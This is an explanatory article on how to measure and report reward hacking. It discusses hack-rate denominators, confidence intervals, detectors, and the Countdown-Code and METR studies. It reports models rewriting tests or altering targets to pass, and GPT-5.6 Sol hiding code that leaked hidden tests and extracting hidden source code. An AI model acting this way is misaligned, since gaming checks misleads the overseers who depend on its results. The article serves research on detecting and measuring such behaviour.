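In the experiment by Booth and colleagues, all four algorithms could learn from the true reward, and for two of them it worked better than any of the rewards the participants had written. This is evidence against the assumption, which researchers sometimes make, that a control trained on the true reward, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues ran, will fail because a sparse true reward is too hard to learn from.

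The comparison is fair only if the proxy-trained agents and the control get the same layouts, amount of training, number of runs and tuning effort. If the researchers tune the learning rate for the proxy-trained agents and reuse it for the control, the control is at a disadvantage. Each agent's figures should come from the checkpoint that scores best on the reward that agent trained on.

If the control patrol robot only reaches (2, 2), the algorithm can't learn to patrol even when patrolling is rewarded. In that case, the proxy-trained robot's true return of 1 doesn't show that a better proxy would have helped. Its proxy return of 10 still shows that it learned to loop.

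### When some runs game the reward and others don't

Training the same algorithm twice on the same reward can produce different policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists several causes, including the network's random starting weights, exploration, chance events in the environment and small differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic. Researchers label runs by their random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, but runs with the same seed can still produce different results. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER twice with the same 100 seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores.

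An average over runs can describe behaviour that no run showed. Suppose a study trains ten patrol robots, and five become patrollers with a proxy return of 6 and a true return of 6, while the other five become loopers with a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 1. A reader who sees only the averages, 8 and 3.5, could conclude that every robot patrols a little and loops a little. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average true return is 1.6 to 5.4, and none of the ten robots has a true return in that range.

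Readers need to be able to match each run's proxy return to its true return, because separate lists of the two don't show how they are related. In this study, five robots had a proxy return of 6 and a true return of 6, and the other five had a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 1, so the robots with more proxy reward did worse at the real task. Another study could produce the same two lists if five robots slowly kept re-entering one station, for a proxy return of 6 and a true return of 1, and five finished the round and then looped, for a proxy return of 10 and a true return of 6. In that study, the robots with more proxy reward would have done better at the real task.

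A study with only a few runs can miss gaming that occurs in a minority of them. If one run in five games the reward, there is a 51 percent chance that none of three runs will show gaming, and an 11 percent chance that none of ten will. After five runs without gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 45 percent, using a one-sided 95 percent confidence bound.

Running a thousand episodes with one trained looper would measure its returns very precisely, but wouldn't show whether the next training run would produce a patroller.

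### Intervals and summaries

Agarwal and colleagues examined how unreliable results from a few runs can be. They trained five algorithms on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs each, and drew smaller samples from those runs to imitate typical papers. They found that settling many comparisons of the median score across games would take 50 to 100 runs, while most deep reinforcement learning papers use 3 to 10.

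Since few laboratories can do that, they recommend reporting an interval with every aggregate score. They compute it by bootstrapping, which means drawing runs at random from the available ones, with repeats allowed, recalculating the score, and repeating this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95 percent of the results. They resample the runs within each task separately and then combine the tasks, which gives reasonable intervals once there are about ten runs per task.

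A reward-gaming study often has only one environment, and bootstrap confidence intervals need more runs in that case. Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals needed at least 20 to 30 runs on a single game to be close to their stated reliability. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap as the default, but suggests checking whether the data suit a method such as Student's t, which can give narrower intervals from the same runs.

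They also recommend the interquartile mean, which limits the influence of outliers by dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averaging the rest. That may be sensible for comparing algorithms, but it could hide gaming, and in a gaming study the outliers may be the main finding. If eight patrol robots have a true return of 6 and two that loop have a true return of 1, the interquartile mean is 6, because the two that loop are in the quarter it drops.

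Their performance profiles avoid this problem. A profile shows, for every score, the share of runs that did better, so here it would show that only 80 percent of the robots had a true return above 5. Agarwal and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the results of every run. For a gaming study, that should mean publishing both the proxy return and the true return for each run and checkpoint.

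### Random actions during evaluation

Many algorithms take some random actions during training to explore. If these continue during evaluation, the returns partly reflect this randomness. Averaging the returns from the last training episodes, which Agarwal and colleagues consider relatively safe, may also include its effect. The rate of random actions varies between studies. Agarwal and colleagues found that the code for DrQ, an Atari algorithm, made 5 percent of actions random in evaluation, while the standard setting was 0.1 percent.

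Random actions can create a gap between proxy and true return even for an agent that isn't gaming the proxy. If 5 percent of its actions are random, the patroller takes one random action per 20-step episode on average. If a quarter of random actions cause a collision, it averages 0.25 collisions per episode and loses 0.5 points of true return. The proxy doesn't count collisions, so random actions alone add 0.5 to the gap. If only 0.1 percent of actions were random, they would add 0.01.

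Added randomness can also hide gaming by interrupting an exploit that requires a precise sequence of moves. Researchers should therefore switch it off for the main results, and use the same setting for the trained agents, the control and the reference policies. But some algorithms learn a policy that is random by design, and always taking its most likely action would test a different policy. For those, the study should keep the learned randomness and say so.

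## Reporting when the true reward cannot be measured directly

In the patrol example, as in the gridworlds that Çağatan and Zhao used, a program can compute the true return exactly. Researchers who study language models can rarely do this, because qualities such as truthfulness are hard to define in a program. They therefore have to use a stand-in for the true reward, and readers have to judge the stand-in as well as the model.

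Many studies use held-out tests, which the model never sees. These take little effort to run, but they cover only what someone thought to test. Expert reviewers can notice problems that no test covers, but they are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree. A second AI judge can check far more answers than people can, but it may share the mistakes of the judge used in training. Gao and colleagues used a judge of this kind, their "gold" model, as a stand-in for the true reward.

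Wahi calls the true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent check measures. "Passed the true check" might mean "passed 40 hidden tests" or "two of three engineers approved it", and a paper should give the specific description next to its headline figure.

### Hack rates and their denominators

When both checks are pass or fail, each attempt falls in one cell of a two-by-two table. The made-up counts below are for 1,000 attempts at programming tasks by a stronger model, with a weaker model's counts in brackets.

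| | Passes true check | Fails true check |
|---|---|---|
| Passes proxy | 720 (60) | 80 (60) |
| Fails proxy | 40 (10) | 160 (870) |

Hacks are attempts that pass the proxy but fail the true check, so the stronger model has 80 hacks and the weaker one has 60. Papers calculate a hack rate from these counts in different ways.

| Hacks divided by | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 80/1,000 = 8% | 60/1,000 = 6% |
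| Proxy passes | 80/800 = 10% | 60/120 = 50% |
| True failures | 80/240 = 33% | 60/930 = 6.5% |

Hacks make up about the same share of all attempts for both models. But they make up five times as large a share of proxy passes for the weaker model, and five times as large a share of true failures for the stronger one.

Dividing the number of hacks by all attempts lets an operator estimate how many hacks to expect in a batch. Dividing by proxy passes shows how far to trust a pass. For the weaker model, half of the passes are hacks. Dividing by true failures shows how often a model that hasn't solved the task appears to have solved it. This last rate comes closest to measuring how readily a model cheats when it is stuck, but it is imperfect because a model may also cheat on tasks it could have solved.

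The 40 attempts that fail the proxy but pass the true check are not hacks. They suggest that the proxy rejects some correct work. If a paper prints all four counts, readers can see this and compute whichever rate they need.

### Countdown-Code

Counting every attempt in the top right cell as a hack is safe only if honest mistakes can't end up there. The environment in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to meeting this condition. The model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once.

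The puzzle comes as two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test. The model returns edited versions of both, and the proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The model can earn this reward by solving the puzzle, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression reaches the original target with the original numbers. A few lines of code that the model cannot access can check this, and the reinforcement learning never uses the result.

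Even this check could count a correct expression as a hack. As printed, the true reward requires exact equality, while the test allows an error of 0.00001, so a correct expression that includes a division could fail through rounding. This can't have mattered much, since hack rates were close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning.

Khalifa and colleagues studied eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained each model directly on the proxy reward, two learned to hack. They then added an earlier stage in which the models learned to imitate 15,599 answers written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes rewritten the test when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers had kept the answers that passed the proxy, as developers commonly do, so the data still included about 190 hacks, or about 1.2 percent of the answers.

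After this stage, several models that had not hacked before began to hack during reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3 percent of the time when it always gave its most likely output, and 85.0 percent when it sampled its output at random. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout.

A control supports the claim that the hacks in the data caused the change. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles. The effect may be less simple in other models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct hacked about 60 percent of the time with no imitation stage. In a separate experiment with 2,000 example answers, 5 percent of them hacks, the 3B Qwen2.5 model's hacking rate levelled off at about 19 percent, so the honest examples may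 have reduced hacking more than the hacks increased it.

The two models also hacked in different ways. When the 7B model hacked, it almost always rewrote the test. The 3B model always changed the target, for instance from 57 to 175 because its expression came to 175. Counting only edits to the test file would have given the 3B model a hack rate of zero.

Khalifa and colleagues define a hack for a single attempt but don't state the denominator of these rates, which is presumably all attempts. Using proxy passes as the denominator would hardly change the rate for the 7B model, but it would matter more for the 3B model. If 60.7 percent of the 3B model's attempts were hacks and another 30 percent were honest solutions, hacks would make up 67 percent of its proxy passes.

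The wording of the prompt also affects the results. The standard prompt asked for edited versions of both files and told the model that it would be rewarded only if the test passed. It also told the model to reach the target from the given numbers, so the intention was clear, but it didn't forbid changing the test. Adding a strict prohibition suppressed the hacking but also reduced the share of puzzles solved to zero. Reporting only the hack rate would have made this look like a success. When hacks were penalized instead, the model's true reward recovered and kept rising.

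### From exact checks to judged ones

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the habit carried over to other tasks by running three of the trained models on HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, two sets of Python programming problems. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. Code with an honest mistake can easily pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. On a LeetCodeDataset problem, the trained Qwen3-8B wrote a general method that mishandled overlapping time intervals, which none of the visible tests contained. On a HumanEval problem about adding up squares, the same model wrote code that returned the expected answers for the two visible inputs and 0 for everything else. Both solutions would be in the top right cell, but only the second gamed the tests.

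The researchers therefore had another language model, GPT-5-nano, read the solutions and identify confirmed cheating. They divided the number of confirmed cheats by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every visible test would get a hack rate of zero without having shown any resistance to hacking. By this measure, training raised the hack rate on HumanEval from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

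The argument for this denominator is sound, but the rate can rise without extra cheating. If a model's passes fall from 100 to 40 while its hacks stay at 10, the rate rises from 10 to 25 percent. A study should therefore report the number of passes alongside the rate. The rate also excludes failed attempts to cheat.

To check GPT-5-nano's labels, Khalifa and colleagues compared them with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

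κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between annotators, and 0 means no more than chance. The reported values range from 0.60 to 0.81, but some are too high for the raw agreement reported beside them. With yes-or-no labels, 75 percent agreement allows a kappa of at most 0.53, yet the HumanEval results list 75 percent agreement with kappas of 0.68 to 0.71. Either the annotators used more than two labels or the figures contain an error, so the accuracy of the HumanEval hack rates is uncertain.

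### A judge that approved without better results

Wahi describes a case from his earlier work on a production system that used a language model to find defects and explain them. An AI judge decided whether each explanation matched the expected reasoning, and an optimiser revised the model's instructions. One revision raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision, the share of reported defects that were real, did not change.

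The problem shows up only in the independent measure, since the pass rate alone looks like a great improvement. Precision covers only part of the task, though. A system that reports 100 defects, 60 of them real, has the same precision as one that reports 200, 120 of them real, but the second finds twice as many real defects. To rule out a real improvement, a study would also need recall, the share of all real defects that the system found.

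Wahi is reporting on his own system, so the case is best read as an example of how this failure happens. He presents it as evidence of exploitation, not as a controlled experiment. He also mentions an incident in which corrupted labels led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules. The fault was in the labels that defined a right answer, and a study could just as easily have used those labels to check the true reward.

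### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

After identifying cheating, a study still has to decide how to score it. METR (2026) showed how much this can matter when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model is predicted to complete half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

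METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
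| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its task set, and even the interval for the lowest estimate extends well beyond 16 hours.

The differences come from how cheating runs are counted. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly in three runs, failing honestly in three and cheating in four. Its success rate is 3/10 if cheating counts as failure, 3/6 if the cheating runs are discarded and 7/10 if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50 percent, so this task would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second and well within it under the third.

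If cheating counts as failure, the score measures how often the model completes the task within the rules. This is the right figure for someone who wants usable work, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly.

Discarding the cheating runs gives an estimate of how well the model would do if it didn't cheat. The estimate is fair only if the model is no more likely to cheat on runs it would otherwise have failed. Discarding runs also removes data where they are scarcest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no results for several informative long tasks, which helps to explain an interval that extends to 11,400 hours.

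Counting cheating runs as successes measures how often the model gets the score by any means, and gives the same figure that an evaluator who never looked for cheating would report. A study that gives all three figures, along with the number of cheating runs on each task, lets readers see how much the result depends on how those runs are counted.

METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. It judged GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities from other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and from the long-term trend.

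#### How METR finds the cheating

METR runs each model six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. This process prevents false accusations of cheating better than it prevents missed cheating, because an unflagged run keeps its score.

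METR published its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A model can't tamper with this kind of check by editing a file, but the result depends on the researchers' judgement, so readers need to know how they scored the designs and how often they agreed.

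### When a detector labels the gaming

Having people check every suspicious run is expensive, so many studies use an automatic detector to label runs as gaming. The reported hack rate then depends on the detector as well as the agent, so changing the detector can change the rate even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, give figures that show how this could happen. They used Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded runs of AI agents doing tasks with typed commands. Its creators had tested AI judges on the same hacks while varying how much text the judges could see. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest runs, the judges caught 82 percent of hacks when they could see both the agent's reasoning and the prompt that told it to hack. They caught 62 percent without that prompt, and 44 percent when the reasoning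 was also removed.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's runs are hacks both before and after training stops it from mentioning them in its reasoning. If the share of hacks caught falls from 82 to 44 percent, the share of all runs flagged falls from about 20 to 13 percent, and a reader would conclude that the model had improved.

Belenky and colleagues trained a small detector that caught 83 percent of hacks on their cleaned test set, compared with 71 percent for an AI judge at the same false-alarm rate. The detector's AUC was 0.947, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen hack above a randomly chosen honest run about 95 percent of the time. It relies even more heavily than the judge on the agents' reasoning, and a version trained without that text caught only 23 percent of hacks. Every hack in the data came from an agent that had been told to hack, so these figures may not hold for models that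 start cheating on their own.

#### Correcting the observed rate

If researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct for them. Let p be the true share of hacks, s the share of hacks that the detector catches and f the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. The share of all runs that it flags is

q = sp + f(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) provides the figures for a worked example. It tests a combination of six detectors on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, of which 21.3 percent were hacks. It reports a recall (s) of 81.7 percent and a precision (the share of flagged episodes that were hacks) of 78.4 percent.

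The detectors caught 375 of about 459 hacks. If those 375 are 78.4 percent of all flagged episodes, the detectors flagged 478 episodes in total, and 103 of those flags were wrong. There were 1,697 honest episodes, so the false-alarm rate f is 103/1,697, or 6.1 percent.

Now suppose another team uses these detectors in a new experiment and they flag 10 percent of episodes. The corrected rate is

p = (0.100 − 0.061) / (0.817 − 0.061) = 0.052,

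or 5.2 percent, about half the observed rate.

The published precision does not apply to the new experiment, because precision depends on how common hacks are. Only about 42 percent of the new experiment's flags would be right. Multiplying the 10 percent by the published precision of 0.784 and dividing by 0.817 gives 9.6 percent, which is nearly twice the correct figure.

The correction is sensitive to errors in f when hacks are rare. A false-alarm rate of 4 percent in the new experiment would give a corrected rate of 7.7 percent, while a false-alarm rate of 8 percent would give 2.7 percent. Detectors can easily perform differently in a new environment or on a new kind of exploit. A study should therefore have people label a random sample of its own episodes and carry the uncertainty in s and f through to the corrected rate.

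#### Circular labels

Shihab and colleagues couldn't afford expert labels for their other 13,091 episodes, so they counted an episode as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that this is circular and base their accuracy claims only on the expert-labelled episodes. The detector-based labels also miss new exploits, as any list of known exploits does.

Their detectors also can't make up for a missing true reward. The detector for specification gaming compares the proxy reward with the true reward, and another checks whether the correlation between them is weakening. Removing either of these two detectors reduced the combined system's accuracy more than removing any of the other four.

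### Validating the true objective with experts

The detectors need a true objective, so Shihab and colleagues had to define one for each of their 15 environments. Three reinforcement learning researchers and two people from industry first proposed definitions independently in structured interviews. The five then went through three rounds of a modified Delphi process, in which experts rate proposals repeatedly until they agree. They rated each objective's relevance from 1 to 5 and gave written reasons. An objective needed a rating of at least 4 from 80 percent of them (four of the five) and a kappa, which measures agreement between raters, above 0.7.

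For the simulated applications, such as a recommender system, the experts also took the roles of users, developers and business managers to look for conflicts between these roles. Separately, three experts labelled the 2,156 episodes, with an inter-rater agreement (kappa) of 0.847.

This is more care than most studies take, and it makes the true objective less likely to be one researcher's whim. But agreement among experts doesn't make an objective right. Five people with similar training may overlook the same thing, and experts who act as users can't show what actual users want. One of the business objectives replaces the share of visitors who click with the share who buy something. A recommender that pressures people into purchases they regret would score well on that objective.

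The panel's agreement also covers only whether an objective is relevant, not whether the program measures it properly. Energy efficiency, for example, is one of the true objectives for the simulated robots. An expert could reasonably rate it 5 for relevance, but a robot that stands still would use very little energy.

It is also unclear whether the Cohen's kappa above 0.7 is an average or holds for every pair of experts, since kappa compares two raters and five experts form ten pairs. Shihab and colleagues say that their approach needs well-defined objectives and is less suitable where people dispute what the objective should be.

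### What to disclose about the true check

A study should name the people who wrote the true check and say whether they also wrote the proxy or built the model. Someone who forgot a requirement when writing the visible tests will probably forget it again in the hidden ones. The study should also disclose who could veto the results. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but also discloses that OpenAI had the legal right to block some of them.

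Readers also need to know whether the check influenced training and whether the model could access it. The check influences training directly if the hidden tests are in the training data, and indirectly if researchers use its results to choose data, prompts or checkpoints. In the control experiment with Countdown-Code, for example, the researchers used the true reward to remove hacks from the training data. That was the purpose of the experiment, but a developer without an exact check couldn't repeat it. A model can also access the check while it works, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the hidden source code. The study should therefore say where the researchers stored the check and which files the model could read or change.

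If a study uses two checks, it should report how often they agree for each verdict, because a single overall percentage can mislead. Two checks that each approve 95 percent of answers at random will agree on 90.5 percent of them, with a kappa of zero. Agreement on the few answers that either check rejects is more informative, and someone should read those answers.

People should also read some of the runs that passed every check. Suppose a detector leaves 900 of 1,000 runs unflagged, and reviewers find three hacks in a random sample of 100 of those. The detector missed an estimated 27 hacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 to 77.
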